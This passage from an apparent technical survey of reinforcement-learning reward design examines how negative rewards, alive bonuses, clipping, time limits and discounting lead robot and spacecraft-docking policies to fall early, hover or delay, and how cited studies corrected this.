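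Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, ran the clearest controlled test. One of his tasks was to balance a two-link pendulum on a moving cart, with an episode ending when the pendulum falls. The usual reward is positive, with a maximum of 10 per step. Kobayashi trained policies on this reward and on the same reward minus 10, which is never positive. He used two learning algorithms, two physics simulators and 12 training runs for each combination. The scores below all use the original reward:

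| Algorithm and simulator | Trained on positive rewards | Trained on negative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-based, MuJoCo | 5,501 | 36 |
| PPO-based, PyBullet | 8,341 | 141 |
| SAC-based, MuJoCo | 8,662 | 36 |
| SAC-based, PyBullet | 7,458 | 140 |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. In MuJoCo, a score of 36 means the pendulum fell after about four steps. The standard deviation across the 12 runs was at most 0.1, so nearly every run learned the same quick fall.

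Kobayashi treats this as a failure of learning, reasoning that subtracting a constant should leave the best policy unchanged. That holds only when all episodes have the same length. When failure ends the episode, subtracting a constant can make failing early the best policy. The best policies in his tests scored about 9,358 over 1,000 steps, or 9.36 per step. After the subtraction, balancing gave a reward of about −0.64 per step, or about −640 over a full episode, while falling after four steps gave a total of about −4. Falling was therefore the best policy under the new reward, and both algorithms found it. The zero at the end was also correct, since no rewards follow a fall.

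Kobayashi saw the same thing on hardware, with a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar. The task was to swing in a coordinated way, the reward was always negative, and the episode ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after termination was set to zero, as is usual, the policy learned to overload a motor as fast as possible. He ran only three trials per method, but the outcome agrees with the simulations.

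#### When another network supplies the reward

The sign is easier to overlook when the engineer doesn't write the reward. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a network called the discriminator learns to tell a policy's actions from those of an expert. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that the expert produced a given action, and a fixed formula turns $D$ into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that the choice of formula brings in a preference about episode length, whatever the expert did:

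| Reward formula | Sign | Effect on episode length |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | always positive | longer episodes |
| $\log D$ | always negative | shorter episodes |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | either, but mostly negative early in training | shorter episodes at first |

The last formula starts out negative because the discriminator can easily recognise an untrained policy.

Their worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and an ideal discriminator, the reward is 0.30 for moving from the first state to the second, 0.48 for the final move, and zero for the backward move. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route totals 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so exact imitation has a lower return than looping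 back.

A policy can even learn from the reward formula alone. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward and the expert's demonstrations had no influence. A simulated one-legged hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score, because that task mostly requires staying upright.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the idea into two quick tests. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or go from the second state to a third that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the policy should keep the episode going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode early. They tried three published implementations of the same imitation method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, and the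 third did the opposite. A benchmark with only one of these tests would have given at least one biased implementation a perfect score.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the time after an episode ends. They treat the robot as having entered a state that lasts forever, and the discriminator assigns that state a reward $r_a$. Ending the episode is then worth $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero, which is $99\,r_a$ at a discount factor of 0.99. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm and human demonstrations, a policy trained on $-\log(1-D)$ without the correction failed completely, while the corrected method learned quickly.

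The correction uses one final state for every ending, so it gives good and bad endings the same value. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested their own version of it in small grid worlds. In one, the episode ends when the policy opens any of four doors, but only the red door counts as success. The policy trained with the correction opened the red door in 26% of episodes, compared with 97% for a policy trained on $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Each figure is based on 60 episodes from three training runs. This result doesn't refute Kostrikov and colleagues' warning about that formula, which concerned tasks where the robot has to stay upright. A task like docking needs separate terminal values for success and failure, which a hand-written bonus and crash penalty already provide.

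### Exit penalties and alive bonuses

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for failing. In the simplified docking task, a penalty above 2 reverses the critic's ranking, so that states near the boundary have lower values than states far from it. The designer has to calculate this threshold from an untrained policy's step cost, which can be much higher than a trained policy's. In the inspection task, with a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 2.5 if calculated from random thrusting at 0.025 per step, but 0.07 if calculated from a trained policy's fuel use.

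A policy gets no signal from a penalty at the end of an episode until it has failed, and discounting then weakens that signal for earlier steps. With a penalty of 3 in the simplified task, leaving after 100 steps has a return of −2.37, not far below the −2 for staying. A larger penalty also means that a risky attempt needs a higher chance of success to be worth making.

The other common remedy is an *alive bonus*, a constant positive reward $b$ for every step on which the episode continues. Schulman and colleagues' constants are alive bonuses, and so is the 0.001 in the inspection task. Over an episode of $n$ steps the bonus adds

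$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{n}\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. The second part is a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ for ending the episode. An alive bonus therefore changes the ranking of policies exactly as a penalty on every ending, including success, would, apart from a negligible remainder when the time limit is distant. At a discount factor of 0.99, an alive bonus of 0.02 is equivalent to adding 2 to the crash penalty and subtracting 2 from the success bonus.

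For walking this works well, because the only ending besides the time limit is a fall. Schulman and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with a discount factor of 0.995, at which 0.05 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 10 for falling. In docking, the bonus also works against success. If $b$ is larger than the step cost $c$, ending the episode by docking is worthwhile only when

$$B>\frac{b-c}{1-\gamma}$$

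With $b=0.05$ and $c=0.02$, the success bonus has to exceed 3. Otherwise, the craft gets more total reward by standing still and collecting the alive bonus.

The equivalence is also a reason to doubt the explanation for the inspection fix. A bonus of 0.001 per step over 300 steps adds at most 0.30, so it affects the ranking no more than raising the exit penalty from 1 to 1.3 would. Random thrusting would still lose 25 times as much reward per step as the bonus adds. If the bonus did fix the problem, the more likely reason is that it arrives at every step and gives the critic something to learn from before the craft reaches the boundary.

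### Clipping and multiplying

Walking robots are usually trained with a positive reward for following a commanded speed and a long list of penalties for effort, jerky motion and bad posture. Early in training the penalties dominate, and the policy can stop them by falling over, which ends the episode. One remedy is to add up the rewards and penalties and replace any negative total with zero. The open-source training package legged_gym has a setting that does this, and its configuration file gives early termination as the reason. The package clips the total before adding any penalty for falling, so the clipping doesn't erase that penalty.

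If no step's reward can be negative, ending the episode can never save the policy anything. The price is that clipping hides the differences between bad actions. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for following the commanded speed and takes one of four actions with different penalties:

| Total penalties | Plain sum | Sum clipped at zero | 0.5 times the exponential of minus the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
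| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.335 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.248 |
| 1.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.112 |
| 6.0 | −5.50 | 0 | 0.001 |

Clipping rewards at zero gives a slightly rough step and a violent one the same reward when both would otherwise be negative. If nearly all of an untrained policy's steps have negative rewards before clipping, it gets almost no information about which steps are worse, much as if success were the only reward.

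Clipping negative rewards to zero can also change which policy is best. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for speed on each of two steps and incurs penalties totalling 1.2. If the penalties are split evenly, each step's reward is −0.1, which is clipped to 0, so the total is 0. If they all fall on the second step, the clipped total is 0.5. Without clipping, the total is −0.2 in both cases. Clipping therefore favours concentrating rough motion in one burst, because once a step's reward reaches zero, further penalties on that step don't reduce it.

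The method is a poor fit for docking. If the reward's only per-step terms are penalties for time and fuel, the method would remove both by setting the reward to zero at every step.

The last column of the table shows an alternative that multiplies the positive part of the reward by the exponential of minus the penalties. The result is never negative, and when two actions have the same positive reward, the one with larger penalties always earns less. Bursts of roughness still have an advantage, but a smaller one than before. In the example, the two steps total 0.65 when all the roughness falls in one step and 0.55 when it is spread evenly.

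Multiplying has its own distortions. Very large penalties become almost indistinguishable: a penalty of 6 gives a reward of 0.0012, and a penalty of 7 gives 0.0005. Penalties also have less effect when the robot is doing badly at the task, because they then multiply a small number. Multiplying can also rank actions differently from adding. An action with a positive reward of 1 and a penalty of 1 has a sum of 0 and a product of 0.37, while one with a positive reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1 has a sum of 0.2 and a product of 0.27. A designer who switches from adding to multiplying has to choose all the weights again.

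### Lower terminal values and fewer exits

Kobayashi changes the value that the critic learns for the last step, rather than the reward. Instead of zero, he uses the critic's estimate for the final state minus a deduction. With a discount factor of 0.99 and his default setting, the deduction is about an eighth of the sum of two gaps. One is between the critic's estimates before and after the last step. The other is between the earlier estimate and the value of receiving the last reward for ever. Both gaps are small when the robot has settled into a steady state, so the deduction mostly affects abrupt endings.

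Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the critic's estimates before and after the last step are −60 and −58. The usual rule gives a fall a value of −1, which makes falling seem far better than carrying on. Kobayashi's rule gives it about −64, slightly worse than carrying on. On the MuJoCo pendulum task with negative rewards, Kobayashi's rule raised the score from 36 to 6,020 with the PPO-based algorithm and to 8,132 with the SAC-based one. It was also the only method that taught the hanging robot to swing.

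The extra pessimism sometimes slows learning. On an arm-reaching task with negative rewards, the PPO-based algorithm scored −11.4 with the deduction and −8.6 with the ordinary zero, where higher is better. A one-off success bonus would cause a more serious problem. The rule treats the last reward as if it could continue forever, so it counts a docking bonus of 1 as a lost return of 100. If the critic's estimate is 0.9 just before and just after docking, the deduction is about 12 and the resulting value of docking is about −10. A docking task would have to apply the rule to failures only. Kobayashi suggests working out which endings should receive the deduction.

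Engineers can also keep a policy from ending an episode early by failing. Dunlap and colleagues trained ten policies with a run time assurance filter that kept the spacecraft from crashing, leaving the area or losing power, and ten without it. At the start of training, the policies with the filter inspected almost all the points, while those without it inspected very few. By the end, both groups completed the task, but the policies trained and tested with the filter used about 16 m/s of delta-v, compared with 11 m/s for the others. Hao did this more simply, by letting the simulated arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The arm could then earn the success bonus by going straight through an obstacle to the goal.

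## Waiting, hovering and time limits

A robot with no incentive to fail early may still not attempt its task. A spacecraft may hover outside the docking boundary until time runs out, and a walking robot may stand still for a whole episode. As with early failure, waiting may be the best policy under the reward or only a local optimum.

Suppose a craft can hover in place and receives a reward $r$ for each step it does so. It could also begin an attempt to dock, with a return of $G$ counted from the attempt's first step. If it hovers for one step and then begins, its return is $r+\gamma G$, so waiting is better when

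$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}>G$$

Hovering leaves the craft in the same state, so the comparison has the same result at every step and the attempt never begins. A designer can cause this by making $r$ too large, or by combining a small $G$ with a heavy crash penalty. Discounting can also delay action when the success reward arrives at a fixed time, no matter how early the robot finishes.

### Rewards for being near the goal

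When the craft is one step from docking, $G$ is the success bonus, so hovering is better if $r/(1-\gamma)>B$, the same condition as for an alive bonus. Suppose a designer encourages the craft to approach by giving it 0.02 for every step it spends within 30 m of the chief. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering there forever has a return of 2, so a success bonus of 1 is too small to make docking better. The remaining distance doesn't matter as long as the craft keeps collecting the 0.02 on its way in, because discounting shrinks the bonus and the hovering rewards lost by docking by the same factor.

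A designer might raise the discount factor to 0.999 so that a distant bonus counts for more. That also raises the return from hovering to 20, so the bonus would have to exceed 20 to compensate. The 2022 docking reward avoids this problem because its shaping term depends on how many metres closer the craft gets, and a hovering craft gets no closer.

During training, the inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* often rotated in place until the time limit, collecting a reward for facing the target. According to the paper, a movement term that discourages staying in one position got the robot out of such local optima.

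*SALSA-RL* (2025), a paper on the stability of learned controllers, changed the rewards of the standard simulated lunar lander to make it hover. The lander normally receives 100 for landing and loses 100 for crashing or leaving the area. The paper removed the landing bonus, added 0.2 per step, set a penalty of 300 for crashing, leaving or touching the ground, and moved the target of the shaping term slightly above the surface. The 0.2 per step would probably not have been enough by itself, because with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds up to at most 20, far less than the landing bonus of 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, however, it could reach 200.

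### A fall that makes every attempt a bad bet

A heavy crash penalty raises the chance of success a policy needs for an attempt to be worthwhile, so a policy that isn't yet that reliable gets more reward by staying away. The same can happen without an explicit crash penalty if a fall ends a stream of positive rewards.

In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid robot to follow speed commands over difficult ground. On stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With the usual reward for matching the commanded speed, the robot never crossed these obstacles.

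The published weights suggest why. With no command to turn, a robot standing upright earns 2 per step for matching the commanded turning rate and 1.1 for its posture. Matching the forward speed earns up to 2 more, but this reward falls exponentially with the square of the error. If the command is 1 m/s and the width of the exponential is 0.5 m/s (an assumed value), a careful crossing at 0.4 m/s earns 3.57 per step and standing still earns 3.14. A robot that falls loses all later rewards, so the careful crossing has to succeed about 88% of the time to match the average reward for standing still. This estimate ignores the smaller penalties and assumes that a failed attempt ends at once.

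Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command. In the same example, the careful crossing now earns 5.07 per step and the required chance of success drops to 62%. Rewarding progress towards a target position is a more common remedy, but their robot can't track its position. The finished policy crossed stepping stones in 99.9% of simulated trials. Their ablation study doesn't isolate the bonus, so the evidence for its effect is their account of training.

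### Discounting and postponed effort

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, ran into delay caused by discounting itself. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to reach a target 1 to 5 m away. Most learned walking controllers follow a commanded velocity, which penalises a robot for slowing down before a jump. Penalising the distance to the target at every moment has a different drawback, because it favours arriving as fast as possible, with needlessly aggressive movements. Rudin and colleagues instead gave the main reward only at the end of the episode:

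$$r_{\text{task}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{T_r}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1+\lVert x-x^*\rVert^2} & \text{if } t>T-T_r\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the robot's position, $x^*$ is the target, the episode length $T$ is 6 seconds and the reward window $T_r$ is 1 second. A robot 1 m from the target earns half as much as one standing on it, and a robot 2 m away earns a fifth. Throughout the episode, penalties apply to collisions, motor torque, abrupt commands and the acceleration of joints and feet. The design was meant to let a robot use whatever route and gait incurs the lowest penalties, as long as it arrives in time.

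The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The robot receives the task reward in the final second no matter how it travels, but the penalties are larger when it is walking, and discounting makes later penalties count less.

An idealised calculation illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the robot has to cover 5 m in 5 seconds, acts 50 times a second, and incurs a penalty at each step proportional to the square of its speed. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the robot minimises its discounted penalty if its speed at step $t$ is proportional to $\gamma^{-t}$, which grows by about 1% per step. It starts at 0.22 m/s, finishes at 2.7 m/s and covers half the distance in the last 1.2 seconds. Its discounted penalty is 39% lower than if it walked steadily at 1 m/s, but its undiscounted penalty, which better reflects the energy a real robot would use, is 48% higher.

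A docking bonus is different because the craft receives it as soon as it docks. Delaying the whole approach by one step multiplies both the bonus and the fuel penalties by $\gamma$, which raises the return only if the penalties outweigh the bonus.

#### The stalling penalty and the results

Rudin and colleagues countered the delay with a penalty of 1 (before weighting) at every step on which the robot moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target. The robot can still wait without penalty once it has arrived, but it can also avoid the penalty farther away by creeping at 0.11 m/s. They describe the waiting and the remedy but do not measure the remedy's effect.

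They did compare the complete method with two alternatives, following a velocity command and receiving the position reward at every step. For each type of terrain, they trained separate policies and recorded the hardest version that each could cross at least 95% of the time in simulation:

| Terrain | Velocity command | Position reward at every step | Position reward in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
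| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The test favoured the velocity policy, which only had to walk more than 4 m and could crash afterwards, while the policy with the late reward had to finish within 0.5 m of a target 5 m away without crashing. However, Rudin and colleagues did not tune the version with a reward at every step, so its results may understate what it can do. Policies trained on the late reward enabled the real robot to jump a 0.6 m gap and climb a 0.55 m box, but that reward also made training less stable.

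Later systems kept the late reward and added stronger incentives to move. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) penalises every step away from the target, and also penalises very low speed commands when the target is distant. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot to run fast among obstacles. Its reward for forward speed increases in proportion to speed, up to 10 per step at 4.5 m/s, which the robot cannot reach. Being at the goal earns the full 10. Running at 3 m/s therefore earns about 6.7 per step and arriving earns more, so the robot no longer benefits from postponing the run. It also receives a penalty of 20 when it stands still far from the goal and faces away from it.

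### Survival bonuses and standing still

An alive bonus discourages early falls, but it can also discourage a robot from trying to walk. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports this effect with a training method that has no critic. The method changes the policy's parameters in random directions, runs complete episodes and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored better.

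The experiments used standard simulated walkers, four of which have an alive bonus. The humanoid receives a reward of 5 for each step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. If a random change makes it lurch forward and fall at step 100, it loses about 4,500 of that reward. Learning to walk requires many such falls, and the method repeatedly produced policies that stood still for the whole episode.

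Standing still was only a local optimum here, since the best humanoid policies that Mania and colleagues trained earned an average reward of over 11,500. They subtracted the alive bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. This was reasonably safe because forward speed also earned a positive reward. But in Kobayashi's pendulum task, subtracting a constant made all the rewards negative, so the best policy was to fall quickly.

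The bonus also distorted published comparisons. One earlier study counted the humanoid task as solved at a score of 2,500, half of what a motionless humanoid earns. Another used 5,280, and Mania and colleagues used 6,000. Mania and colleagues suggest the bonus was included to help policies whose actions vary randomly, which keep moving anyway. But a PPO experiment described below shows that such policies can also learn to stand still.

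### Real endings and artificial cut-offs

All of these waiting policies eventually reach a time limit, and the training algorithm has to assign a value to what comes next. After a docking or a crash, that value is zero. But a time limit often exists only to divide training into manageable episodes, and the craft could have carried on. In that case, the critic should bootstrap from the last state.

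Current software calls a real ending a *termination* and an artificial cut-off a *truncation*. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping only at truncations as standard practice for the family of algorithms it uses. The distinction is easy to lose in code. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, notes that the next value stored in memory after a truncation belongs to the first state of a new episode. The program therefore has to supply the old episode's final value separately.

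#### What happens when the two are confused

The simplified docking task from the previous section charges 0.02 per step and has no penalty at the time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering for ever has a value of −2. If the critic has learned this value and the craft is still hovering at the last step, bootstrapping gives

$$\delta=-0.02+0.99\times(-2)+2=0$$

Nothing unexpected happened, so the policy doesn't change. If the program treats the limit as a real ending, the middle term disappears:

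$$\delta=-0.02+0+2=1.98$$

The update now strongly reinforces whatever the craft was doing as time ran out. Docking from the same state with a success bonus of 1 would give 2.98, so running out of time gets about two-thirds as much credit as docking.

The error also spreads to earlier steps. When the policy and critic do not receive the time, hovering looks the same at every step, and a limit of $T$ steps looks like a $1/T$ chance that the episode will end. One-step updates then settle at

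$$V=\frac{-0.02}{1-0.99\,(1-1/T)}$$

This is −1.82 for 1,000-step episodes, −1.34 for 200 steps and −0.67 for 50 steps. Waiting appears less bad when training episodes are shorter.

When rewards are positive, the error has the opposite sign. For a walking robot that earns 1 per step, the correct value is 100. If the program treats reaching the time limit as a fall, the last step gives a $\delta$ of −99, which discourages the actions that kept the robot upright until then.

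Bootstrapping after a real fall is also wrong. If the critic's estimate for the fallen state is 90, the estimated return for the fall is $1+0.99\times90$, or about 90, when it should be 1.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by running episodes past their nominal limit before calculating returns. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the discounted rewards still missing after $k$ extra steps total at most $r_{\max}\gamma^{k}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing this bound from 100 to 1 takes 459 extra steps.

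Chen and colleagues' humanoid should be able to walk indefinitely, so they mark the end of the fixed training period as a time-out, which makes the critic bootstrap. They also mark a time-out when the robot comes within 2 m of the edge of its terrain, which they regard as running out of usable ground, and when a joint moves faster than 50 radians per second, which they regard as a safeguard for the simulator.

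Bootstrapping at a boundary could also reduce the incentive to leave early. In the simplified docking task, an exit treated as a cut-off has a value of about −2, the same as staying, so leaving has no advantage. This works only if the critic's estimate at the boundary is accurate. It also doesn't make staying better than leaving, so a boundary that matters for safety still needs a penalty.

### Experiments with time limits

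Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In a time-limited task, the aim is to do as well as possible before a deadline. They treat the deadline as a real ending and add the remaining time to the policy's and critic's inputs. In a time-unlimited task, each training episode stops at a time limit, but the robot should be able to continue past it. For these tasks they bootstrap at the limit, which they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

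A small grid shows the difference. Two corners contain goals worth 50 and 20, each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and every episode ends after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three policies:

- The policy with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The policy with bootstrapping at the limit headed for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, which is right if the limit is artificial.
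- The ordinary policy, with neither change, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.

The ordinary policy is wrong under either reading of the task, because its value estimates mix steps after which the episode continued with steps at which it ended.

#### Tasks with a deadline

Pardo and colleagues ran PPO with and without a clock on 19 standard simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds per task. The clock improved performance and stability on many of them. Without it, policies often started equally well and then stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to better policies reaching the time limit more often, which gives the critic more contradictory results for states that look alike. Without discounting, these contradictions are larger, and training without a clock often failed badly. In one such case, a simulated one-legged hopper learned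 to stay in place and collect its alive bonus.

With a clock and a 300-step limit, the same hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining extra distance and falling too late to be penalised. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". It is the correct solution to the task as posed, but would be useless for a robot that has to keep going. Rudin and colleagues set the length of their reward window partly to avoid the same behaviour. If the window is too short, the robot jumps or leans towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot crash.

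#### Tasks that continue

Pardo and colleagues also trained the hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping at the time limit clearly outperformed standard PPO. Even with training episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which moved each time the cube reached it. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The policy trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained without it. Each delivery earned a reward of 1, and only with bootstrapping could the critic's value estimates include deliveries that would have come after the training limit.

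Pardo and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which a larger store of past experience made learning worse. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the store's size had almost no effect. A policy's chance of timing out in a given state changes as it learns, so old records that treat time-outs as real endings become misleading.

Many policies work well enough without either correction. The limit may be so long that episodes rarely reach it, the robot's position may roughly indicate how much time has passed, or heavy discounting may make the end of the episode unimportant. Bootstrapping also depends on accurate value estimates for the states where training episodes are cut off, and Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to give the critic data from those cutoff states.

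### A timeout penalty without a clock

The 2022 docking task of Hamilton and colleagues has a penalty of 1 for reaching step 1,000, but the policy receives only position and velocity. When the craft is hovering 50 m from the chief spacecraft, the policy receives the same input at step 10 and at step 999, so it cannot learn to speed up as the deadline approaches.

If its input omits the time remaining, the critic also cannot estimate the penalty's effect correctly at each step. For a craft that always hovers, with the study's discount factor of 0.988633, the correct value is practically zero at the start, −0.32 with 100 steps left and −1 at the last step. One-step updates instead converge to about −0.08 at every step. The penalty therefore gives the craft only a slight incentive to move, which does not grow as the time limit approaches.

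It can also discourage good behaviour. Suppose a craft is 30 m from the chief and approaching at just under 0.2 m/s, about 50 steps from a safe docking. The success bonus and remaining shaping rewards give this state a value of about 0.66. If time runs out at that point because the craft started slowly, $\delta$ is about −1.66. The update then discourages a sound final approach, although the mistake was the slow start hundreds of steps earlier.

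A per-step penalty works better for a policy without a clock because it is the same at every step. In their 2024 version, Hamilton and colleagues subtract 0.01 per step and list no timeout penalty in the reward. The limit is 2,000 steps, and the policy again has no clock. But the per-step penalty brings back the risk of early failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever has a return of −1, the same as crashing immediately.

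Rudin and colleagues gave both the actor and the critic the remaining time because their reward depends directly on it. A robot standing 5 m from the target can still get there with six seconds left, but not with one. Their earlier training set-up had bootstrapped at the time limit, which suits a robot that follows velocity commands indefinitely. In the new task, the limit was the actual end of the task and both networks had the remaining time as an input, so the team removed the bootstrapping, and training became more stable. Bootstrapping would have added the critic's estimate of rewards after the final second, a period that no episode ever reached.

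Rudin and colleagues could also use the remaining-time input to control the robot after training. They could make it walk continuously by holding the target 3 m ahead and feeding the policy a constant remaining time. Shorter times produced a faster gait.

### Choosing how to treat the limit

If the real craft could continue past the time limit, the critic should bootstrap at the limit, the policy needs no clock, and a step cost is a better way to encourage speed than a timeout penalty. If the deadline is real, for instance because a battery will run out, the future value at the limit should be zero, the policy and critic both need the remaining time as an input, and a timeout penalty makes sense. The 2022 docking task mixes the two approaches awkwardly, since it penalizes missing the deadline but provides no clock.

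Giving a policy a clock can be dangerous, because the policy may take more risks when time is short. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this with a car stuck in a queue. Staying in line gives the car a 50% chance of advancing one place, while overtaking gives it an 80% chance of advancing but a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With one place to go and unlimited time, a car that stays in line always arrives eventually, while one that keeps overtaking arrives 89% of the time. With only one step left, overtaking is better because it has an 80% chance of success, compared with 50% for staying in line. The policy with a clock learned to adjust its risks to the remaining time and distance.

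Worse, the docking reward would encourage a craft to speed towards the chief when it no longer has time to dock. A craft at rest 60 m from the chief with 35 seconds left cannot dock in time, because docking would take about 44 seconds even with full thrust and full braking. It can still collect shaping rewards by accelerating towards the chief, and because a crash and a timeout carry the same penalty, the reward gives it almost no incentive to stop before a collision. The simulation ends at the deadline, but a real craft would keep moving. A crash penalty well above the timeout penalty would discourage a collision before the deadline. The reward would also have to penalise a craft that is still closing in too fast when time runs out, to prevent a collision just afterwards.

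## Why a large reward at the end may teach little

A policy may fail to learn docking even when the reward ranks it above every other behaviour. That ranking is based on complete returns, but training uses only noisy estimates, and the early estimates come from episodes in which the craft never docks.

### How far back a bonus reaches

Discounting multiplies a bonus that arrives in $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$. The table shows how much of its face value remains:

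| Discount factor | 100 steps away | 500 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988633 (2022 docking task) | 32% | 0.33% | 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.66% | 0.004% |
| 0.998 | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The policy learns from the difference that one action makes, which is even smaller. In the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, an action that lets the craft dock in 499 steps instead of 500 raises the discounted value of the bonus by about 0.00004. At a steady 0.21 m/s, the shaping term immediately adds 0.0026 for the same progress, about 70 times as much.

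Multiplying the bonus is a poor substitute for a higher discount factor. To be worth 1 from 500 steps away, a bonus must be 304 at the study's discount factor, but only 1.65 at a discount factor of 0.999. Both choices give the bonus the same value at the starting point, but the larger bonus encourages the craft to hurry near the target, where it should be slowing down. Ten steps before docking, the bonus of 304 makes it worth accepting an extra crash risk of about 1.1% to arrive one step sooner, compared with about 0.06% for the smaller bonus and higher discount factor.

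In a single update, a docking affects fewer of the earlier actions than discounting alone suggests. PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which weights the critic's error $\delta$ from $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ is a second setting between 0 and 1. Hamilton and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.904496$, which makes $\gamma\lambda$ about 0.894. If the craft docks unexpectedly, the resulting error has 33% of its full weight for the action 10 steps earlier and 0.4% for the action 50 steps earlier. Actions before that get credit for the docking only after the critic has learned higher values for the states in between.

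A policy can still learn to dock when the final bonus is heavily discounted. The docking controller in *From Orbit Matching to Docking* has a discount factor of 0.99 and a success bonus of 100. When the paper's five controllers ran in a fixed order, the docking stage took about 815 one-second steps on average. At the start of a stage that long, the bonus is discounted to only 0.03. Yet the docking controller succeeded in all 1,000 of its own test episodes. It also received penalties for distance and speed at every step, and presumably learned mostly from those.

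### Separate discount factors for penalties and bonus

Raising the discount factor gives the bonus more weight many steps before the end, but step costs also add up over a longer period, which strengthens the incentive to fail early.

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, faced this conflict while training a simulated Mars lander. A high discount factor suited the landing bonus and a lower one suited the guiding terms. With one discount factor for everything, adding the bonus made the results worse. They therefore discounted the two parts separately:

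$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\left[\gamma_s^{\,k-t}\,s_k+\gamma_b^{\,k-t}\,b_k\right]$$

Here $b_k$ is the landing bonus, $s_k$ is the sum of all the other rewards at step $k$, and $\gamma_b$ is larger than $\gamma_s$. One critic learns to estimate the combined total $G_t$. The update subtracts this estimate from the observed total. The difference, called the *advantage*, determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

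Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar applied the method to docking in *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*. Their task was a simulated version of the Apollo manoeuvre in which the command module turns round and docks with the lunar module. They used a discount factor of 0.98 for the penalties, 0.995 for the docking bonus, and a bonus of 1,000. The average test docking took 116 one-second steps. For an approach of that length, the choice of discount factors changes the balance between the bonus and a steady penalty of 1 per step:

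| Discount factors | Bonus, seen from the start | Total penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 for both | 96 | 45 | 2.1 |
| 0.995 for both | 559 | 88 | 6.3 |
| 0.98 for penalties, 0.995 for the bonus | 559 | 45 | 12.4 |

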